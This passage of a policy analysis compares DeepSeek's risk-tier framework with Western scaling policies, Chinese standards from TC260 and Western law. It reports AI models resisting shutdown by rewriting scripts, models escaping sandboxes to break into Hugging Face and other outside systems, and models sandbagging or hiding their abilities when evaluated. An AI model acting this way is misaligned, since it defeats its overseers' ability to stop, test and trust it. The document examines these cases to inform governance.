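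The shutdown result would not move the model out of L1, because the tier depends on capability. It should still come up in the assessments, because DeepSeek asks what a model tends to do and includes resisting shutdown in its definition of loss of control. The company could decide that the remaining risk was unacceptable and stop the release. But the accounts of the policy give no maximum acceptable rate for such behavior, so one reviewer could accept a rate of 40% because the model is too weak to do much harm, while another could send the model back for more training.

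The more relaxed view is defensible because a model that edits a shutdown script but can't copy itself to another computer or hide for long is fairly easy to stop. The operator can end the process or switch off the machine.

DeepSeek's tiers reserve the extra scrutiny for models with high capabilities, which could lead a busy reviewer to assume that less capable models are necessarily less risky to deploy. Concordia itself warns that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk." A model doesn't need frontier capabilities to rewrite a script, and people also run open-weight models as agents, with access to files and commands and often without guardrails.

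The outcome could also depend on one word in the definition of L1. Cheng describes an L1 model as one whose *risk* is below that of the strongest open-weight model, while Liu refers to its *capability*. Under Cheng's wording, V4 Pro's tendencies might count towards its tier. Concordia found it clearly less inclined than the other models to avoid harmful persuasion, so DeepSeek might have to place it at L2 for manipulation, which would require a red-line analysis and a committee decision. Liu's wording is probably closer to what DeepSeek means, since Guancha refers to benchmark performance and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* also defines L1 by capabilities.

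Suppose DeepSeek's next model matched the best open-weight model at hacking but was weaker than GPT 5.6 Sol, and GPT 5.6 Sol was the best closed model. DeepSeek's model would be at L2 for cyberattacks, even if it never resisted shutdown. The company would have to analyse it against the red line, apply safeguards that keep working after release, consider a staged release and consult the committee. If the model matched GPT 5.6 Sol, DeepSeek would also have to document a safety margin or keep the weights private.

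### What other Chinese developers have done

Other Chinese developers also tightened their releases in late 2026. According to press reports, their measures restrict particular models or uses but, unlike DeepSeek's framework, set no thresholds for future releases.

MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The company will provide those capabilities separately to a limited number of approved research institutions in China.

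MiniMax's tests of M4 gave it good reason to be careful. The model broke modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly reported breaks. It also found and fixed many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It could combine several flaws to escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment), gain higher privileges on an outside computer and attack MiniMax's infrastructure. The company strengthened its defences as a result.

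Under DeepSeek's rules, a model with these abilities would very likely be at L2 or L3 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek hasn't yet shown how it will apply its published rules, so MiniMax's decision about one model is better evidence that a Chinese developer will hold something back. But MiniMax hasn't published a general rule, so outsiders can infer little about how it will treat its next model. The decision also doesn't fulfil the promise to publish a framework that MiniMax made when it joined the Seoul commitments.

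Ma doesn't explain how MiniMax restricted the capabilities. If the company trained them out of a model whose weights people can download, users may be able to restore them with a little fine-tuning.

The choice of recipients also suggests that safety may not be the only motive. The full version of M4 goes only to domestic institutions, although security researchers in other countries could use it to fix the same open-source code. That restriction would fit China's new export controls on AI as well as it would fit a concern about misuse.

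Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have both announced measures to make their advanced models less capable of cyberattacks, with the aim of limiting the risks of publishing weights. This could be more useful than a ban in the terms of service, because it changes the model that people download. Whether it works depends on how much hacking ability remains and how easily users can restore the rest, and neither Guancha nor Ma reports test results on that.

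Ma also lists Moonshot AI among the companies that have reportedly introduced restrictions to curb misuse, but gives no details. Judging by that description, they are probably usage limits, which would have little effect on downloaded copies of Kimi K3.

| Developer | Reported measure | Type of measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Risk tiers, red-line analysis and committee approval for future releases | Framework |
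| MiniMax | Some M4 capabilities only for approved domestic research institutions | Restriction on one model |
| Zhipu | Vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 before the company published its weights | Staged release of one model |
| Alibaba and Tencent | Less ability to carry out cyberattacks in advanced models | Safeguard within the models |
| Moonshot AI | Restrictions to curb misuse, with no details reported | Probably usage limits |

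None of these companies has given up open release. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek posted its policy, TechNode reported that Alibaba had released another open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications told the Global Times that the industry was raising its requirements for frontier models and was not abandoning open source. That fits DeepSeek's written policy. It is still unclear whether the other companies have adopted a lasting requirement or made an exception for a few unusually capable models.

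## How Chinese policies compare with Western scaling policies

DeepSeek's policy covers roughly the same dangers as the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and it has more detailed rules than any of them on publishing weights. It contains much less about what the company may do with a dangerous model it never releases. Most of this comparison uses DeepSeek to represent Chinese practice because no other Chinese developer seems to have published a comparable framework.

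The Western frameworks, some of which still use the older name "scaling policy", changed substantially in 2026. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, Google DeepMind added a lower set of risk levels, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework after one of its models came close to the top of the framework's scale.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

From September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful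 would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations by itself. It retains two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

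- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

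Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, the case that worries Anthropic most. The company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

Besides competition, another reason for the change may be that a promise to stop at a threshold is hard to keep if the company can't tell whether its model has reached it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and subjective.

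Liu reports that Anthropic has since delayed its next model anyway, moving the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for safeguards. This counts in the company's favour, but outsiders can't rely on Anthropic to delay future models, because it is free not to.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest duty to halt of the four. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model at High makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI won't deploy it without sufficient safeguards. A model at Critical could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI promises to halt its further development until the company has specified safeguards that would be sufficient.

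OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026, when it found that its upcoming Astra model might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Separately, an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped during testing and broken into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra, suspended about two weeks of other training and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated its abilities. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost.

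OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model at Critical on 1 September, and OpenAI has since released the model. So an American developer did stop work over a threshold, but only briefly. The duty to halt may be changed or dropped, because OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite only when Astra was already close to that level.

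Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on critical capability levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. On 17 April 2026, version 3.1 added tracked capability levels for significant but less severe risks. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). One of them concerns a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation.

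Google's tracked levels resemble the Shanghai framework's yellow lines, but they cover risks that themselves need managing. Google already had separate "alert thresholds" for early warning. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the new governance section "thin" and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control to the company's earlier concerns about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In the previous version, which METR quotes, the test for a dangerous model was whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The test is now whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which is stricter because a model can contribute to an attack that other tools also make possible. However, Meta has softened its language on halting.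 It used to say it would "stop development" if it couldn't reduce a critical risk, but the matching sentence now refers only to a list of measures.

### DeepSeek's policy next to the Western four

The table uses OpenAI's 2025 text. The DeepSeek column relies on press accounts of its policy.

| | DeepSeek | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk areas | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control |
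| What triggers action | Capability relative to the best open and closed models | Capability thresholds | High and Critical thresholds | Tracked and critical capability levels | Substantial contribution to a catastrophic scenario |
| Internal use | No separate rule reported | Public analysis of the riskiest internal models | Safeguards for some large-scale internal use, and during development at Critical | Safeguards for high-risk internal use, but not for misuse risks | Risk summaries for authorities "as appropriate" |
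| Security of weights | Protection against theft and unauthorised access | At least its current controls | Set standard from High upwards | Recommended levels, or parity with similar models | Depends on the risk rating |
| Open release | Separate approval, by tier | No rule | New assessment, including fine-tuning tests | Allowed if benefits outweigh risks | Allowed after risk assessment |
| Duty to halt | Release only | Depends on competitors | Development, at Critical | Release until risk is acceptable; development until weights are secure enough | Until safeguards are validated |
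| Outside evaluation | Optional | Required in narrow cases | If OpenAI sees a need and it is feasible | As needed | Where appropriate |
| Publication | Statement with each model | Risk report every three to six months | Results and reasoning for major releases | Reports on individual models | Report for each release |
| Who decides | Ethics committee, for weights at L2 and L3 | Chief executive and a safety officer | Leadership, advised by an internal group | Internal governance bodies | Two senior executives |

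All five companies cover chemical and biological weapons, but they differ on whether to cover manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). DeepSeek covers manipulation and, as far as the press accounts show, sets no such numerical threshold. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the area where DeepSeek's V4 Pro and OpenAI's Astra both raised concern.

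DeepSeek's policy is weakest on internal use. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a policy that covered only releases would not have applied to it. DeepSeek tests its models during training, and its definition of loss of control includes a model improving itself. But the accounts mention no limit on how its own staff may use a model that fails those tests. A company that automated its AI research could take a large risk without releasing a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated AI research.

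Western rules on internal use also have gaps. Google DeepMind requires safeguards for high-risk internal use if a model is close to automating AI research. If the model could instead help someone make a weapon, the company still has to secure the weights, but it doesn't require those safeguards.

Google DeepMind bases its security levels for model weights on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. But it may accept weaker protection if that matches how other developers protect similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect the most dangerous models at roughly RAND's level 4, but doesn't promise to reach that level itself.

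DeepSeek has the most developed procedure for open release. It requires testing without the service's filters, which addresses a danger that Google DeepMind leaves to a general weighing of benefits and risks. OpenAI goes further in one important way by saying that its testers should fine-tune any model whose weights it plans to publish. The accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention fine-tuning tests.

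None of the five gives an outsider a veto. Anthropic comes closest to independent control through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its board. The trust must approve outside reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success should not depend entirely on AI companies' continued business. They see nearly everything and publish their criticism. The trust can demand a review, but otherwise Anthropic requires one only when it has heavily redacted a report on a highly capable model.

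DeepSeek promises less than that but has arguably done more than it promised, since it paid Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro before publishing any policy. Concordia would struggle to meet Anthropic's test of independence if most of its income came from developers.

### When a rival's release raises the limit

DeepSeek sorts its models into tiers by comparing them with other companies' models, so the same model can be subject to strict rules one month and light ones the next. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on an agreed 0-to-100 test of hacking ability, and the best closed model scores 70.

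1. DeepSeek builds a model that scores 55. This puts it at L2, so the company carries out a red-line analysis and the ethics committee approves the release. The best open-weight score is now 55.
2. A rival with no comparable policy publishes a model that scores 63, which becomes the new best open-weight score.
3. DeepSeek's next model scores 60. It is now at L1, and DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety assessments, with no red-line analysis and no committee vote.

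The model in step 3 is more capable than the one in step 1 but gets less scrutiny. It would have been at L2 at the start. The limit moved because a rival released a more dangerous model, not because DeepSeek decided that a score of 60 had become safe. The three releases together raised the best open-weight score by 13 points, but each developer can claim to have added little because the individual increases were 5, 8 and 0.

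The usual reply is that only added harm matters. After step 2, a criminal can download the model that scores 63, so withholding one that scores 60 would protect nobody and would deprive researchers and security teams of a useful tool. This is largely right for step 3 on its own. A fixed limit of 55 would put DeepSeek at a disadvantage without making anyone safer.

The reply works only if the two models are real substitutes. If DeepSeek's model ran on a laptop and the rival's needed a data centre, publishing DeepSeek's would give many more people the same ability. The reply also doesn't justify step 2, which made things worse by 8 points. If every developer expects its rivals to publish soon, each can argue that its own release will make no lasting difference.

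The argument about added harm is weaker still for the boundary between L2 and L3, which depends on closed models. Suppose the best closed score rises from 70 to 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 75 then drops from L3 to L2 and no longer needs a documented safety margin. But the closed model comes with filters, and its developer can ban users, so publishing the DeepSeek model's weights would still give criminals something they could not get before. DeepSeek's strictest rule therefore loosens whenever the leading closed developers make progress, which the argument does not justify.

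DeepSeek has some protection against this. Its red lines describe real-world outcomes and don't change with competitors' scores, and it won't release a model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. But it has to carry out the red-line analysis only at L2 and L3, and a rival's release can move a model out of those tiers. A simple remedy would be to require the analysis for every model above a fixed score, such as 50.

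Western companies use similar reasoning, mostly at a later stage:

- OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It also has to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.
- Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. The previous version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), gives the example of a rival's public model at the same critical level with weaker protections, which would make Google's own release less likely to add much risk.
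- Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the danger from others. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how it compared itself with competitors and admit when the absolute risk is high.

Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones, but mainly to anticipate risks and choose tests.

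The main difference is that a rival's release can change a model's tier at DeepSeek, while OpenAI and Anthropic have some thresholds with fixed baselines. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In the example, a model over such a threshold in step 1 would still be over it in step 3, and the company would have to justify weaker safeguards openly, whereas at DeepSeek the model changes tier automatically.

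OpenAI's clause has its own weakness when the other developer publishes weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove most of its protections, so almost any filter on a hosted service would count as a stronger safeguard. A very capable open-weight release from China could therefore give OpenAI grounds to lower its safeguards considerably, provided it judged the overall risk to be no higher.

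### How twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

The broadest comparison of Western frameworks suggests that DeepSeek could match them without doing very well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement.

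Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from not doing things that at least one developer already does. The gap between the median and the best existing practices was largest in governance, at 20% versus 75%.

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Their plans against loss of control were often little more than research directions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. The researchers warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken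 standards across the industry over time.

The percentages need some caution because the researchers work at SaferAI and measured the companies against SaferAI's own proposed framework, which few developers had set out to follow. They scored whether a commitment appeared in the text, so a company could get no credit for careful work it hadn't written down, or get credit for a good policy it ignored. The scores are also out of date for companies that have since rewritten their frameworks. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for the version that still had the unconditional promise to pause.

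The study includes no Chinese company because none had published a framework by then, and DeepSeek's policy came a year later. Based on press accounts, DeepSeek would probably gain points for having an ethics committee and for separating its evaluators from its release managers. It would lose points where the other companies did, because it works from four risk areas chosen in advance and asks for a "sufficient" safety margin without giving a number. Scoring the policy properly would require its original wording, because the study's method depends on quotations.

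### What the law adds

A developer that breaks its safety commitments can face legal consequences in California and the European Union, whereas no Chinese law requires DeepSeek to have a frontier safety framework or to follow one. GovAI notes that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for these Western rules.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the developers it covers to publish a framework and follow it, including when they use their models internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate". By penalizing broken promises, the law could therefore encourage developers to promise less.

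The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. Signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has met its legal obligations. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

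The Code is also more specific than SB 53 about thresholds. In the passage METR quotes, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. DeepSeek's tiers would meet the latter condition for a model like V4 Pro, which is at L1. A DeepSeek model at L3 would have no tier above it, so the company would have to add one, perhaps by turning its red lines into measurable levels.

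These laws have already affected what companies write. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets SB 53 and the Code. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the company's main framework. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. Keeping these documents separate may prevent regulators from enforcing the more ambitious promises in the main policies, though no court has tested that.

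China's rules apply earlier than California's and address different risks. Under the interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The CAC's power to block a service is stronger than California's power to fine a company afterwards. But the rules concentrate on content and data, and they exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, even if the model is dangerous. Their requirements for a company that publishes model weights without running a service are less clear.

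A Chinese developer needs permission to launch a chatbot, but no one can hold it to the red lines it sets for itself. If DeepSeek published an L3 model without the safety margin it promised, the CAC could act only if the company had also broken some other rule. A Californian developer can launch without a permit but may have to pay a penalty if it ignores its own framework.

The European Commission's first list of signatories to the EU Code, from August 2025, included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but no Chinese developer. Meta had refused to sign. The Code remains open, so a Chinese company may have joined since. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so staying out of the Code doesn't exempt DeepSeek or Alibaba from the law. If one of their models counts as having systemic risk, the company has to show the AI Office in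 some other way that it is managing that risk.

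## How TC260 writes frontier risk into Chinese standards

A Chinese regulator could hold DeepSeek to its red lines only if a rule contained them. That rule would most likely come from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that the CAC guides on AI safety. A general AI law seems further off. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* cites two state media articles from April 2026 that opposed a unified law as too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

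Every September since 2024, TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and recommended measures. Loss of control has become more prominent with each version, and the latest describes models that resisted being shut down. TC260's tests for generative AI have changed much less, and they focus on what a model writes.

### Three versions in three years

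TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), released on 9 September, covers risks ranging from bias and misinformation to easier access to biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control over advanced AI. Weapons and loss of control were therefore already known and permitted subjects in official Chinese documents when CAICT's drafters largely left them out of the AIIA commitments three months later.

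Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that TC260 attributed the update to progress "beyond expectation", including reasoning models and small, capable open models that made AI much easier to deploy. The committee added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an addendum calling for ultimate human control over AI. It also warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and end up "vying with humanity for control".

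TC260 explained how extremists could use models to learn how to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Models learn from very broad data that may include basic knowledge about these weapons, and some can look up more with search tools. The explanation is useful to developers because it identifies two things to control, the training data and the tools.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says the drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own data and technology support centre, and companies. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng said the biggest change was the attention to AI agents. He said models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their mistakes now affect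 the physical world.

| Version | Loss of control | Catastrophic risk | Severity grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (September 2024) | On the list of risks | Biological and chemical weapons | The idea of grading AI systems, without risk levels |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | A separate principle; a warning about AI that seeks power | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, with an explanation of how models could spread the knowledge | Five risk levels and three criteria |
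| 3.0 (September 2026) | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown and hiding abilities; concern about self-improvement | A call to study shared norms; cyberattacks that agents start by themselves | The same three criteria, with more emphasis on matching measures to the level of risk |

### Models that resist shutdown or hide their abilities

In the passage Jiang quotes from version 2.0, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) said a future struggle for control "cannot be excluded". In version 3.0, it describes behaviour that has already occurred and warns that a model pursuing a goal may take system privileges without permission, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions.

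A box in the text gives three kinds of case, which TC260 takes from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were being evaluated and then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

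TC260 names no companies or models. The third case closely resembles the incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. The first case also fits how DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved in Concordia AI's later tests.

TC260 classes this behaviour as a safety risk inherent in models, alongside hallucinations. It puts AI's escape from human control in a separate category of "derivative" risks, with effects on society and the environment. The classification matters because a developer can test for a defect in its own model and try to fix it, but can't do much by itself about a risk to society. TC260 also recognises that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable, which is awkward for a regulator like the CAC that depends on tests before release.

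The preface discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. TC260 says this self-acceleration has already begun to appear, and calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The Western thresholds for automated AI research, by comparison, are meant to trigger further measures.

The wording on catastrophic risk is similarly cautious. TC260 wants people to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with such risks, but in that paragraph it proposes none and calls AI innovation the first priority (第一要务). Elsewhere in its principles, TC260 more firmly calls for prompt measures against risks to human survival, but does not say there what level of danger would require them.

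The section on cyberattacks is more concrete. TC260 distinguishes criminals who use AI to attack more easily from agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. It says the second case could lead to a large incident without warning. A filter for malicious requests would miss such an attack because the user's request was legitimate.

### The five risk levels

Version 2.0 has five levels of risk, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people use the AI (the application scenario), how capable and autonomous it is (the level of intelligence), and how widely people use it (the scale). Version 3.0 has the same three criteria and an annex on grading, so it presumably keeps the five levels.

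An electricity company could use one model in three ways. The grades in the table are illustrative, because the names of the levels show their order but not the boundaries between them.

| Use of the model | Scenario | Level of intelligence | Scale | Plausible level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts maintenance reports | Office work | Writes text for staff to check | One substation | Low |
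| Recommends which power lines to switch on or off | Critical infrastructure | Makes plans that a person approves | One city | Considerable |
| Switches the lines itself | Critical infrastructure | Plans and acts alone | Several provinces | Extremely serious |

The level rises between the first and second rows mainly because the scenario changes. A mistake in a report wastes an hour of someone's time, while a bad recommendation could black out a hospital if a tired controller approves it. In the third row, nobody has to approve the action, and a single error could affect millions of people. The company could lower the level by restoring human approval or limiting the agent to one city.

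This is a reasonable way to regulate an electricity company, but it works much less well for the developer that supplied the model. The model is the same in all three rows, yet TC260's criteria give it three different levels depending on the use. DeepSeek's policy would assign it one set of release conditions.

A developer about to publish a model's weights does not know the scenario or scale of its use, because anyone may download the model and use it for anything. The scale criterion can also understate risk. One person who uses a model once to make a pathogen is a very small user, as is a laboratory that runs an unreleased model to automate its own research.

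Of the grading criteria, only the level of intelligence describes the model itself. TC260 could develop it into a capability threshold, but a general measure of intelligence would not be enough, since a model that is mediocre overall can still be excellent at finding software flaws. TC260's planned national standard for supporting the grades is a method for classifying and grading AI *applications*, so it will probably also start from how people use a model.

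### From yardstick to filing requirement

Wen argues that TC260's framework already has some regulatory force. In the Chinese interview, which 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces, he calls it a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can use to assess a company even though it isn't mandatory. Companies should therefore meet it before a regulator checks, which should also win users' trust.

He gives no example of a regulator using it this way. His argument is plausible, though, because the CAC guided the drafting and its support centre took part. A company that had never considered one of the listed risks would struggle to explain why to an official. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) claimed only that version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

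An earlier TC260 document on generative AI is the best evidence that the committee's guidance can acquire real force. The CAC's 2023 interim measures did not specify what a proper security assessment involved. The TC260 document did, and it gained force in three steps.

1. On 29 February 2024 it published TC260-003, a technical document with basic security requirements for generative AI services. A company filing a service with the CAC was to assess itself against the requirements and submit the results.
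2. In April 2025 the requirements became a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November.
3. Companies use the requirements to prepare for the CAC's filing process.

TC260-003 gained most of its practical force as soon as the CAC expected an assessment based on it, even though it wasn't a national standard. The upgrade to GB/T status fourteen months later left the requirements formally voluntary. Whether TC260's guidance binds a developer therefore depends much more on how the CAC uses it than on the type of document.

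### What the generative AI requirements test

TC260-003 is mostly about content. Its annex lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. None covers a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon or its tendency to escape human control.

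TC260 does address severe risks in the general provisions, where it advises companies to watch for long-term risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and pay attention to the possible use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. But it attaches no test or pass mark to this advice, so a company could complete the whole assessment without finding out whether its model had any of these abilities.

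For the content test, a company draws at least 1,000 questions from its bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

TC260 couldn't extend this method to frontier risk just by adding questions about nerve agents. A 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude remarks but not for working instructions for a weapon. Another problem is that the test measures the answers a model gives, whereas a frontier test has to measure what the model could do without its safeguards.

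Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security kept the drafts' focus on current harms rather than frontier risks. Earlier in 2025, Concordia AI had noted that frontier risks were appearing in plans for technical standards. A new risk is easier to mention in such plans and in TC260's framework than in a finished standard, because nobody has to work out how to measure it.

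TC260 released a practice guide on AI emergencies on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0. The guide sets out how to classify, grade and respond to incidents, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, it does not explicitly address frontier risks. It would help a company after an incident, but other rules would have to cover whether the company can release a dangerous model.

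### The AI safety working group

TC260 announced WG9, a working group on AI safety, on 20 March 2026 and began recruiting members, as Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reports. WG9 had 89 member organisations by TC260's standards week in Zhuhai, which began eleven days later. They include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, so some foreign companies can comment on drafts as members.

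SESEC lists Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, as WG9's chair. Concordia AI, his laboratory's partner on the Shanghai framework, has since joined WG9, and Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair. The people who know China's voluntary safety texts best can therefore propose parts of them as national standards.

The influence of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia has limits. The CAC proposed the mandatory standard on AI agents, and China Mobile leads the drafting. The two organisations also have to persuade members that would bear the cost of new tests. A company can easily support a red line that depends on expert judgement in a voluntary framework, but it may strongly oppose the same red line in a standard it could fail.

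At its first meeting, in Zhuhai, WG9 discussed a plan for AI security standards, eight new proposals for 2026, five standards already in development and two foreign-language translations. It met again in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 representatives from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards there, which may include some or all of the eight from Zhuhai.

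### Standards for AI agents

Nearly all the identifiable TC260 projects closest to frontier risk concern agents. In its 2026 work plan, TC260 made agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards. It then published a 90-page report on autonomous agents, which Concordia AI summarised that spring. The report divides an agent's abilities into perception, planning, memory and action. It identifies 11 threats to these abilities and proposes eight standards, six of them priorities for the next one to two years.

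| Project | Stage | Link to frontier risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic security requirements for agent applications (mandatory) | The CAC had proposed it by April 2026; China Mobile is leading the drafting | Human intervention in high-risk operations; emergency shutdown |
| Data processing security for AI agents | Proposal in April 2026 | Approval by two people for some high-impact uses |
| Security framework for agents | First of the six priorities in TC260's report | Could set common terms and controls for the later standards |
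| Security testing and evaluation of agents | Priority in the report | Could include tests for resisting shutdown or evading controls |
| Security of agents that work together | Priority in the report | Could cover failures that spread from one agent to another |
| Security classification of agent applications | Priority in the report | Could require stricter controls for more dangerous uses |
| Classification and grading of AI applications | TC260 was recruiting experts after version 2.0 | Could put the framework's risk grades into a national standard |

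The mandatory standard is the most important of these because companies will have to comply with it. It covers agents on phones, on computers and in the cloud, from design to maintenance. Developers and operators will have to control which tools an agent may use, keep logs, monitor its behaviour and be able to stop it in an emergency. An emergency stop is unreliable if the model can rewrite the shutdown script, so a serious test of this requirement would also have to check for loss of control.

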